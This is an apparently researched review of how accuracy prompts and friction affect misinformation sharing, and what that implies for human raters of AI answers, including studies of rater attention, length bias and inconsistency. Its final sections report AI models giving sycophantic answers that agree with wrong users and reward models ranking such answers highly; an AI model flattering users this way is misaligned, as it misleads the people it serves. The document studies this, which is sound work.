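A separate academic team ran the Twitter trial in 2021 and 2022. It combined three experiments, lasting 8, 9 and 22 days, with 75,763 very active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about the "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian anti-vaccination protest. The treatment group's advertisements, almost three a day, came from a set of 50 videos that all mentioned accuracy. The researchers counted retweets that linked to low-quality sites or, in the Canadian experiment, contained the protest hashtags. The treatment group shared 3.7% fewer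 of these than the control group. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw any of the advertisements, and adjusting for this gives an estimated fall of 6.3% among those who did.

The Twitter figures leave out a fourth experiment, in which the messages had no significant effect on 81,290 less active users who hadn't shared such links recently. There is good reason to treat it separately, since the Facebook messages didn't affect such users either. But pooling all four experiments shrinks the fall to 0.8%, which is no longer significant.

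People seem to have made somewhat better choices about what to share in both trials. Among recent sharers on Facebook, misinformation posts fell by 2.9% and other posts by 0.6%, a significant difference. The corresponding difference on Twitter was only just significant (p = .040), and low-quality links did not fall significantly as a proportion of what people tweeted.

#### Smaller effects than in surveys

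In surveys, accuracy prompts typically cut willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. The effects in field trials are smaller, though the comparison is loose because the surveys averaged ratings of willingness while the trials counted people or posts. Lin and colleagues list several reasons to expect the gap. Many users never look at an advertisement, website ratings and software identify misinformation only roughly, and people may not predict their own behaviour well. The first two reasons apply less to people rating AI outputs, because a developer can put a reminder where raters have to see it and can test them on answers with known faults.

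Lin and colleagues argue that even small effects can matter on social media, because when one person doesn't share a post, fewer people see it and can pass it on. Raters don't normally pass their ratings to one another, so a developer can't count on small effects growing this way.

The one-hour result also depends on the choice of time window. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video. They found no meaningful change in what people posted, but at most about 7.5% of the targeted users had seen a video, so the result is weak evidence about whether the manipulation video works. However, when they varied the time window, they found significant effects in opposite directions in the same noisy data. They estimate that the effect of a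 one-off accuracy prompt lasts between several seconds and an hour, so one hour and several shorter windows are all defensible for the Facebook trial.

The Facebook and Twitter paper by Lin and colleagues apparently has no journal version yet. It came out as a preprint in February 2024, and in August 2026 Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where one author works, still listed the paper without a journal.

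Light interventions looked less promising in *It's the Algorithm*, a field experiment on a web search engine. Giving users information had no significant effect on their engagement with misinformation websites, while ranking those sites lower cut engagement by more than half.

### Explaining before sharing

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tested a more demanding step. In the study, 501 Mechanical Turk workers rated how likely they were to share each of 24 political headlines, half of them false. Before each rating, about half of the workers had to respond to the prompt "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false."

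On a six-point scale, willingness to share false headlines averaged 2.11 in the control group and 1.79 among those who wrote explanations. The averages for true headlines were nearly the same, at 2.17 and 2.20, so explaining made people more selective, with no sign that it made them reluctant to share in general. Explaining produced nearly all of the discernment in the experiment, because the control group hardly distinguished between true and false headlines.

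Writing an explanation takes time, makes people consult what they know and suggests to them that accuracy matters. Fazio did not test these effects separately, so the experiment does not show whether a pause alone would have worked.

A larger experiment found more reluctance. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) assigned 1,668 people to four groups in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*. The first group only decided what to share. The second first judged whether each headline was accurate, the third also wrote reasons, and the fourth also ticked reasons on a checklist.

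| Step added | Fall in sharing of true headlines | Fall in sharing of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy | 18% | 37% |
| Writing reasons as well | a further 14% | a further 27% |
| Ticking a checklist as well | a further 18% | a further 17% |

Together, the first two steps cut the sharing of false headlines by about 54% and of true ones by about 29%. The third step, a checklist, then reduced both about equally. In absolute terms, none of the three steps reduced the sharing of false headlines significantly more than the sharing of true ones.

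Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the ratio of false to true posts shared matters more than the absolute difference. Suppose someone shares 20% of true posts and 10% of false ones, and an intervention lowers these rates to 15% and 5%. The difference is still 10 points, but if the person sees equal numbers of true and false posts, false posts fall from a third to a quarter of what they share, which would be a gain for a platform.

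However, the ratio can improve even if people get no better at telling true posts from false ones. In the bell-curve model used to calculate d′, the same person could end up sharing 5% of true posts and 1.9% of false ones just by becoming stricter. False posts would then make up 27% of what they share instead of 33%. A platform might welcome this too, but it would not help a rater choose between two answers.

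Participants' beliefs about the headlines suggest that asking for reasons partly just made them stricter about sharing. Even when they didn't have to give reasons, they shared headlines they had judged false only about 6% of the time. Asking for reasons mainly made them less willing to share headlines they had judged true, some of which really were true. Fazio may have found a cleaner effect because her false headlines were easier to recognise, and she warns that results could differ when suspect stories are harder to spot. Faults in AI answers are often hard to see, so the less favourable experiment is probably the better guide.

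### Comparing clicks, warnings and fact-checks

These experiments used different headlines and participants, so we can't tell from them which intervention works best. *Combating misinformation*, a 2024 megastudy led by Fazio, tested nine interventions in the same setting with 33,233 Americans. Many of the interventions improved discernment, both in what people shared and in what they judged accurate. The improvement in accuracy judgments is encouraging for AI feedback, because a rater's job is closer to judging than to sharing.

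In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared four interventions using a design that resembles a rater's choice. During the 2022 American midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 Twitter users two true and two false political tweets and asked whether they wanted to retweet one.

| What happened before the decision | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | Proportion of shared tweets that were true |
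|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 30% | 52% |
| An extra confirmation click | 24.4% | about 30% | 55% |
| A warning about false news | 16.5% | 38.1% | 70% |
| An offer of fact-checks for the false tweets | 14.4% | 22.2% | 61% |
| Rating each tweet's accuracy and partisan slant | 13.9% | about 30% | 68% |

The extra click made a difference of only 3.6 points, which could easily be chance with an average of 700 people per group. The fact-checks greatly reduced the sharing of false tweets, but also made people less likely to share true ones. When participants rated the tweets first, they shared half as many false ones but no more true ones, so many shared nothing.

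The warning asked people to think carefully before retweeting and reminded them that a lot of false news was circulating. It cut false sharing by 11.5 points and raised true sharing by 8.1, so total sharing hardly fell. Of the four interventions, it comes closest to making people choose the better item. But we can't conclude from the last column of the table that individuals chose better, because the people who still shared may have differed from those who stopped.

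Guriev and colleagues also fitted a model of why people share. They concluded that the interventions worked mainly by making people care relatively more about their reputation as a reliable source, or by making sharing take more effort, and that changes in belief about what was true explained almost none of the effects, even for fact-checks. An anonymous user clicking a thumbs-up has no reputation to protect. A paid rater may worry about quality checks, which could have a similar effect.

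Platforms may be able to encourage accuracy without discouraging sharing. *I Think This News Is Accurate* found that people who had to endorse a headline's accuracy shared less fake news and more real news. A rating interface could do something similar by labelling its button "I think this answer is correct" rather than "I prefer this answer".

#### The platforms' own prompts

Platforms have added friction of their own. Facebook has encouraged users to read articles before sharing them, according to *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders*. Fazio mentions that Instagram asks people who are about to post a bullying comment whether they are sure. Guriev and colleagues report that in October 2020 Twitter began prompting people to add a comment before sharing a tweet.

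After showing a prompt, a platform can easily count how many people open the article or abandon the comment. Neither count measures whether they chose better, because people may open an article and still believe a false claim in it. Some academic evidence on friction has a similar gap. In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) found that each additional click substantially reduced the sharing of false political statements among French Facebook users. But they tested only false statements, so the clicks might have reduced the sharing of true ones just as much.

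Notices that a post is disputed or unverified have had mixed results. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recount that Facebook removed its early red flags after they made people more likely to click on the flagged posts. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) estimated in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa* that warning flags had no effect among users in Kenya and Nigeria.

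Lin and colleagues found that people on Facebook almost stopped resharing posts once fact-checkers had identified them as misinformation. Facebook labels such posts, warns anyone who tries to reshare them and may show them to fewer people. The study compared sharing before and after the fact-check, and interest in most posts fades anyway, so the notice may have caused only part of the drop. Such a notice also requires someone to know already that the post is false, and a developer who knew that about an AI answer wouldn't need a rater to find out.

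### Fading and clicking through

The Facebook and Twitter trials suggest that the effect of a reminder fades quickly, but that frequent reminders can keep working. About one message a week had no detectable effect on Facebook over three weeks, while almost three a day reduced low-quality sharing on Twitter throughout the campaigns. The platforms, users and outcomes also differed, so comparing the trials can't isolate the effect of frequency.

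Lin and colleagues found no sign that the Twitter effect weakened from day to day, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a decline of 0.2 percentage points a day, which would erase a 3.7% reduction in less than three weeks. They credit the variety of their 50 videos with keeping people from tuning out. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study had no comparison group that saw the same video repeatedly.

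The survey experiments by Pennycook and Rand and the 2021 replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues leave it unclear whether the effect fades within a single session.

Repeated content can also weaken an intervention. In Fazio's experiment, participants had seen half of the headlines a few minutes earlier. Prompting them to explain lowered their willingness to share false headlines by 0.42 points when the headlines were new and by 0.22 points when they were repeated. Fazio suggests that familiar headlines seem truer, so explaining corrects less. Prompts to deliberate might likewise help raters less when they keep seeing the same mistake in different answers.

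None of these experiments shows whether people learn to click through friction without thinking. Guriev's participants made a single sharing decision, and Fazio's wrote at most 24 explanations. People probably do learn to, given how quickly most of us dismiss cookie notices. Friction could still reduce sharing on social media after that, because the extra step remains a nuisance. But it wouldn't improve feedback, because a rater who has stopped thinking about the step takes longer to give the same answer.

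### Judging every item

Facebook users who have doubts about a post can leave it unshared without anyone noticing, but raters usually have to judge an answer despite their doubts, and then judge hundreds more.

Much of friction's effect on social media comes from people declining to share. A rater who has to pick one of two answers can't decline, so friction improves the choice only if it makes the rater doubt the worse answer more than the better one. A "no preference" option would let hesitant raters abstain, but developers would then lose some sound judgments along with the bad ones.

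Friction also takes up more of a rater's time than a social media user's. Someone who shares two posts a day will barely notice a ten-second delay, but for a rater making 300 comparisons, the same delay adds 50 minutes, and a one-minute explanation for each adds five hours. Raters paid a fixed amount per comparison would have good reason to write as little as they can.

Raters would also see prompts far more often than the Twitter users did. In the longest Twitter experiment, users the campaign reached saw an average of 48 messages in 22 days. A rater who got a reminder with every comparison could see that many in a morning. So it may be better to show reminders occasionally, vary their wording and save the slower steps for comparisons where a mistake is especially likely or harmful.

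## How raters of AI outputs read, decide and err

Prompts to deliberate can only correct errors that come from too little deliberation, so their value depends on how carefully raters already work. Researchers have recorded what raters read, how long they take, whether they give the same answer twice and which qualities they rate highly. Much of the recorded behavior looks like haste but usually has other possible explanations. Raters may skim because they have already seen enough to decide, or make mistakes because they don't know which answer is right even after reading every word.

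### What raters read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied what raters look at by blurring the text of 1,000 comparisons, except for the words under the mouse pointer. The 300 raters, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for online studies, each chose the more helpful answer in ten pairs. Three raters judged each pair. The user's prompt and both answers together averaged 356 words.

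In 54% of trials, the rater went back to a part of the text after leaving it. Raters returned to the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of trials, the answer they rejected in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Among those who went back, 74% finished on the answer they chose, perhaps as a last check before submitting. Such a check may catch a glaring fault in the chosen answer, but the rater doesn't reconsider the other answer. A rater who doesn't look at the prompt again can also miss that an answer ignores half of the request.

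Raters also stopped reading early. The words they skipped clustered near the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected, so they often seem to have decided partway through. This does little harm if an answer starts badly, but it is riskier if an answer starts well and makes a false claim in the last paragraph. Still, raters who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words), so there was no sign that skimming alone made judgments less consistent.

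Slower reading didn't make judgments more consistent either. Raters who disagreed had spent slightly longer on each word (338 milliseconds, against 315) and had more often gone back and forth between the two answers, while re-reading in general was more common among raters who agreed. A close or confusing pair of answers probably causes both the back-and-forth and the disagreement, so these differences don't show that re-reading helps or that going back and forth hurts. Agreement also doesn't show that raters are correct, because three raters can all be misled by the same confident mistake.

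The blurred screen itself made reading more laborious. In a pilot, some participants complained that it slowed them down, while others enjoyed it or felt more focused. The raters' choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, whereas the dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement with their own raters. The comparison is rough because the raters were different, but it gives no reason to think that the extra effort made choices more reliable.

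In one example from de Langis and colleagues, a rater looked closely and still made an odd choice. A user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other rambles about mayonnaise and includes the remark "it's used as a weapon". The rater's pointer lingered on that remark, and the rater chose that answer. The rater may have been amused or misunderstood the task, but didn't overlook the strange part.

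### How long a judgment takes

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional raters as they compared answers in conversations of three to five turns. Excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds, they took an average of 57.4 seconds (median 47) to judge which answer was more helpful and 56.2 seconds (median 48) to judge which was more harmless. The raters later watched a replay and explained their reasons, which took another four and a half to five minutes per comparison. A developer who wants reasons for every choice can therefore expect to pay for several times as much labour.

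Raters take longer on harder material, though perhaps not as long as they should. *JudgmentBench* had 51 practising lawyers evaluate AI-written legal work, such as a client email or a list of counterarguments. The researchers had instructed a model to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version of each piece. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two versions and 4.73 minutes to score a single version against a detailed rubric.

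At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 1.92 minutes is enough to read about 460 words. In half of the comparisons, the two versions differed in length by about 600 words or more, so many of the lawyers can't have read both in full. They saw each version in two comparisons, which saved some reading, but the three comparisons for a task together leave time for only about 1,400 words, probably well short of the combined length of the three versions.

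The faster method nevertheless gave better results. The lawyers preferred the version that was meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put the two versions in the intended order only 54.2% of the time. Filling in a rubric is a different task from choosing between two versions, and the extra minutes go into checking points that may have little to do with how the versions differ, so this result doesn't mean that thinking longer makes lawyers' judgments worse.

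Length explains a good part of the lawyers' success. Always picking the longer version would have given the right answer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again, with the weaker version replaced by a new one that was longer than the excellent version. The lawyers had preferred the excellent version 70.3% of the time, but now did so only 43.7% of the time. If being longer helps a version as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the excellent version's original advantage over chance was associated with length. Preferring longer versions may be partly justified, because a longer memo can cover more issues, and the rewritten versions may have improved in other ways too.

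#### Are slower judgments better?

Developers can't reliably identify careless judgments from time alone. Raters may be quick because they didn't read the outputs or because the pair was easy, and slow because they were conscientious, the pair was hard or they were interrupted. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging abnormally fast reading as possibly poor work, whereas decision researchers often treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference.

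In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested whether faster choices indicate stronger preferences. They used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers with four judgments per pair. They ranked each worker's comparisons by speed and trained a reward model to predict larger quality gaps for the faster ones. The model performed poorly. When they instead used agreement among the four judgments to indicate preference strength, accuracy on an outside benchmark was 3.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

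MultiPref's workers also answered extra questions about each pair, which, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, lengthened the recorded times and may have obscured the signal. Their experiment also concerned how strong a preference was, not whether it was right. Testing whether slowness helps would require randomly assigning raters to take more or less time over pairs with known faults. Reading logs and time stamps can't replace such an experiment, and the nearest evidence is still the news experiment, in which time pressure lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

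### The same question twice

Careless raters should sometimes contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on personal information about them, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their preference in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

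With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance. Participants could also answer that the two outputs were about the same, so those who didn't repeat a preference hadn't always reversed it.

A simple model gives a feel for the 68%. Suppose a person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time, making slips independently. The chance of the same answer on both occasions is then

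q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.68 gives q = 0.8, so one answer in five would be a slip. The same calculation gives slip rates of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. These are rough estimates, because the calculation leaves out "about the same" answers and assumes that raters have a settled preference to report. They suggest there may be a fair number of slips to remove. But random slips largely cancel out, so developers mainly need more data to make up for them.

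Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rated answers from 21 AI models. They identified 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same standard reply to "Hello". Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for an outdoor treasure hunt.

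The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as people having no real preference and 14 as people making up a preference on the spot. They attributed only four to measurement faults, such as confusion or careless reading. But they based these classifications on the text and the scores, without asking the raters. A careless click explains a score of 10 for a polite greeting about as well as a missing preference does. The geocache question has a right answer, so inattention seems the more likely explanation there. The researchers reply that people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, but someone can pass a check and lose concentration ten minutes later.

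Inconsistency can also change the apparent majority view. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could easily miss that the two requests match, however closely they read.

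The 18.6% figure shows that verdicts depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but not that the remaining annotators are right. The pattern may partly reflect the rating scale. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severe annotators can look reliable just because they are severe. The annotators were also judging requests, not AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

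Some inconsistency probably comes from forcing people to choose when they see no difference. Raters in the study by He and colleagues could answer "neutral", and did so in 31.1% of comparisons for helpfulness and 43.9% for harmlessness.

### What ratings reward

Ratings lean in certain directions, and errors that share a direction do more damage than random ones. Participants in PRISM said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, then rated up to four answers to each of their own opening prompts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what 1,396 of these participants said they valued with what they rewarded in 29,347 ratings.

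They measured twelve features of each answer by computer. Seven were stand-ins for qualities in the survey. For example, they used similarity in meaning between the answer and the prompt as a stand-in for helpfulness. The other five, including length and formatting, were not in the survey. For some of these features, the table shows the change in rating, on a 100-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase. These estimates come from comparing answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen.

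| Feature of the answer | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Together, the five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did. Adding only the five features raised the explained share from 19.5% to 23.1%, while adding only the stand-ins raised it to 22.6%.

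This doesn't show that people care more about length than about truth. The stand-in for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and at that size a longer answer often contains more useful content. Chen and colleagues also found that people who highly prioritised a quality tended to favour the models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. So people seem to reward the qualities they say they value, as far as they can perceive them.

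People's perception of an answer depends partly on its surface features. They rated longer answers as more factual and informative. Chen and colleagues also cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. They also cite evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them.

Accuracy prompts could backfire. A rater who is reminded to think about accuracy but can't check the facts may rely more on whatever makes an answer seem accurate, such as its length or confident tone. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to test such prompts on pairs in which the shorter or more hesitant answer is correct.

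#### Mistakes that nobody should miss

Raters sometimes miss faults that take no knowledge to spot. In PRISM, a model would occasionally repeat the user's message back. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who scored such a reply 47 once and 1 another time, and in another case the scores were 91 and 50. It is hard to imagine anyone liking these replies, so the high scores are about as clear a sign of inattention as ratings can provide. We can't use them to estimate how common inattention is, because the researchers found them by searching for people who had contradicted themselves. That search would miss anyone who carelessly gave a useless reply 91 every time.

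Missed factual errors are harder to interpret, because the rater may not know the facts. De Langis and colleagues recorded raters skipping text, so raters may sometimes never see the false statement. But they asked people which answer was more helpful and didn't check the answers for factual errors, so we can't tell from their records how many errors raters missed by skipping.

### Working conditions and shared errors

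*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that a rater's state at the time, including mood and attention, affects which answers the rater prefers, and that raters who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. In the paper's main example, people under sustained distress come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Collecting more judgments, which developers often hope will deal with individual lapses, might therefore not be enough.

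Suppose that raters in an ordinary state prefer the more comforting of two answers with probability p₀. Strain raises that probability by δ, and a fraction f of all judgments come from raters under strain. The share of judgments in favour of the comforting answer is then

p₀ + f × δ

Suppose p₀ is 50%, strained raters make a fifth of the judgments, and strain adds 15 percentage points for those raters. The overall result is then 53%. Hiring ten times as many raters under the same conditions leaves it at 53%. Checking whether raters agree doesn't detect the bias either, because raters who share a bias agree more.

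Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of n and the judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, then N raters carry about as much information as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the size of the bias harder to measure, but it doesn't make the bias larger.

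All these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. The evidence that annotation work causes distress comes mostly from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material all day. Comparing two answers about an everyday topic such as beef patties is presumably less distressing, although some raters do judge conversations about suicide or abuse, and some may also do moderation work.

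The same arithmetic would apply to ordinary tiredness if tired raters share a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. A change in ratings from tiredness seems at least as likely as one from distress. Developers could use their time stamps to check for both, by testing whether raters' choices drift over a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, once they account for changes in topic and instructions. If choices drift with tiredness, shorter shifts might help more than reminders, because tired raters have little energy for extra effort.

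### Inattention, inability or liking

Most of these observations are compatible with all three sources of rater error, as the table shows.

| What the rater did | Inattention | Inability | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the end of an answer | Missed a fault they would have recognised | Gave up on details they couldn't follow | Had already found the answer they liked |
| Picked the longer answer | Used length to save reading | Used length in place of knowledge | Enjoys detail |
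| Changed their choice on a repeat | Was careless at least once | Guessed both times | Was in a different mood |
| Gave a high score to an echo of the user's own message | Didn't read it | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Only the echoed messages point clearly to inattention. The lawyers' short reading times show that they skimmed, but they might have made the same choices after reading everything. The mayonnaise answer looks more like liking, and the reactor requests look more like inability. These are single examples, so we can't infer from them how common each source is.

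Researchers could test why raters choose a faulty answer by giving them pairs in which one answer contains a known mistake. This would be more direct than asking raters to explain their choices, since people can give reasons even for choices they never made. The researchers would ask raters who picked the faulty answer to look again, without a hint, and then point out the mistake to those who kept their choice. A rater who switches after looking again was probably inattentive. One who switches only after learning of the mistake probably couldn't find it, and one who still prefers the faulty answer likes it for some other reason. A comparison group would have to look again at pairs without a planted mistake, because some raters change their minds whenever someone asks them to reconsider.

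## Human preference for sycophantic answers and the effect of warnings

Raters sometimes reward an AI answer for agreeing with the user when the user is wrong. Researchers have looked for this preference in training datasets and in experiments where people talk to assistants about their own lives. It appears in most of the studies but is usually modest, and in the datasets raters often favor agreement most clearly when the user is right. Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them slightly lowers their opinion of it. Hardly anyone has tested whether warnings also help people tell deserved agreement from flattery.

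### The first evidence from preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that records which of two AI answers crowdworkers found more helpful. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict the crowdworker's choice:

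P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more of it and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight raters seem to give the feature. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and a sum of 0 gives 50%.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to an α of about 0.24. If agreement and truthfulness both had that weight, an answer that agreed more with the user but was less truthful than its rival would score 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 and win half the time. So raters who care about truth can still provide no useful signal when truth and agreement conflict.

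The formula predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. But it only adds features up, so it can't show whether people preferred agreement more often when the user was right than when the user was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using 266 common misconceptions. For each, a model wrote a helpful answer that corrected the user and explained why. It also wrote 4,096 answers agreeing with the user, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the correction and the agreeing answer.

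The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, defined as those that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, rated as more likely to be true. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices, had the same weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the helpful correction 45% of the time.

These crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's mistake, so their own pride wasn't at stake, although some may have shared the misconception. They couldn't look anything up and did worse on harder items, so they probably erred more because they couldn't tell which answer was right than because they were inattentive or preferred agreement. A reminder to think about accuracy would not have given them the facts. The test was also deliberately severe. It used the most persuasive of 4,096 wrong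 answers, which raters don't normally face, so it doesn't measure how often they reward sycophancy in ordinary work.

The study tested something like an accuracy prompt on the reward model but not on the crowdworkers. When the researchers put a user's request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the answers the reward model ranked highest were less sycophantic.

### What later datasets show

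*Social Sycophancy*, by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), introduced ELEPHANT, a set of measures for a subtler kind of agreement, in which answers protect a user's self-image more than they should. In one example, a longboarder who has had bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. An answer that accepts this framing offers tips for building confidence, but a person who replied to the question said that the fear was normal and worth listening to.

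Cheng and colleagues applied four of the measures to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, using GPT-4o as the judge. Two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM, in which people from many countries rated answers to their own prompts. The preferred answers were more likely than the rejected ones to comfort the user without criticism and to use hedged, indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest coping with a problem instead of acting on it.

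Raters seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more than bad advice. Comfort is often appropriate when someone asks for help, so this preference is less worrying than it first sounds. An accuracy prompt can do little to change it, because comforting sentences are rarely false. The evidence also partly reflects the preferences of an AI, which are included in UltraFeedback, the source of 99 of the requests.

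#### Agreement that users deserve

To learn whether raters reward agreement with users who are wrong, researchers must determine whether each user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* for three datasets: HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two models' answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

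The researchers, who work at Meta, had an AI model label each user's claim as, for example, valid, invalid or contested. The model also rated each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses what the user said). In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

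| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference as weak, and ties are the most common result in every dataset. But ties don't show whether raters like agreement, because the two answers were equally agreeable. Where the answers differed, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. That is close to the roughly 56% that the 2023 analysis would suggest, so the two studies differ more in emphasis than in results.

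What the newer study adds is a breakdown by the kind of claim the user made. The figures here are gaps in percentage points.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

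In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the user's claim was valid than when it was an invalid claim about morals or relationships, as good raters should. In Chatbot Arena, they favoured agreement most when the user had made an invalid claim of that kind. The exact size of this exception is uncertain because a category needed only just over 100 comparisons to be reported. If this category was near that minimum, its margin of error would be about 14 points either way, and the gap would still be above zero.

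Chatbot Arena is also the dataset in which people vote on answers to their own questions, while in HH-RLHF crowdworkers play the part of a user. The comparison can't show that having a stake caused the difference, because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, though people may plausibly be more forgiving of an answer that takes their side in a real quarrel. The effect of higher stakes was also inconsistent. The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

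All these results depend on an AI grader's judgment of who was right, and that judgment is hardest to trust on moral questions. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, although the researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on their labels. Two other AI graders also found positive overall gaps in all three datasets.

The breakdown matters more than the average when designing a deliberation prompt. If raters mostly prefer agreement when the user is right, a prompt should ask them whether the user's claim is correct rather than warn them against agreeable answers. A developer whose data resembled Community Alignment would have little sycophancy of this kind to remove.

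### People judging answers to themselves

Developers can train on feedback from crowdworkers, who compare answers to a stranger's question, and from users, who rate answers to their own. A user who clicks a thumbs-up under advice about their own marriage has a stake in the answer, and has more reason than a crowdworker to enjoy being told they are right. The user also knows things about the situation that a crowdworker doesn't, and may have a better idea of whether the advice is useful.

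*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which most human judges had found the narrator at fault, then read an AI answer that either supported or criticised the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI.

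Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic answers higher for quality, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale when they read about a stranger's conflict and by 0.46 when they discussed their own, a rise of about 9% in each case. So people don't need a personal stake to prefer an answer that takes the user's side. Comparing the two figures can't rule out that a stake matters, because the experiments used different conflicts and answers, and the readers had to imagine themselves in the narrator's place.

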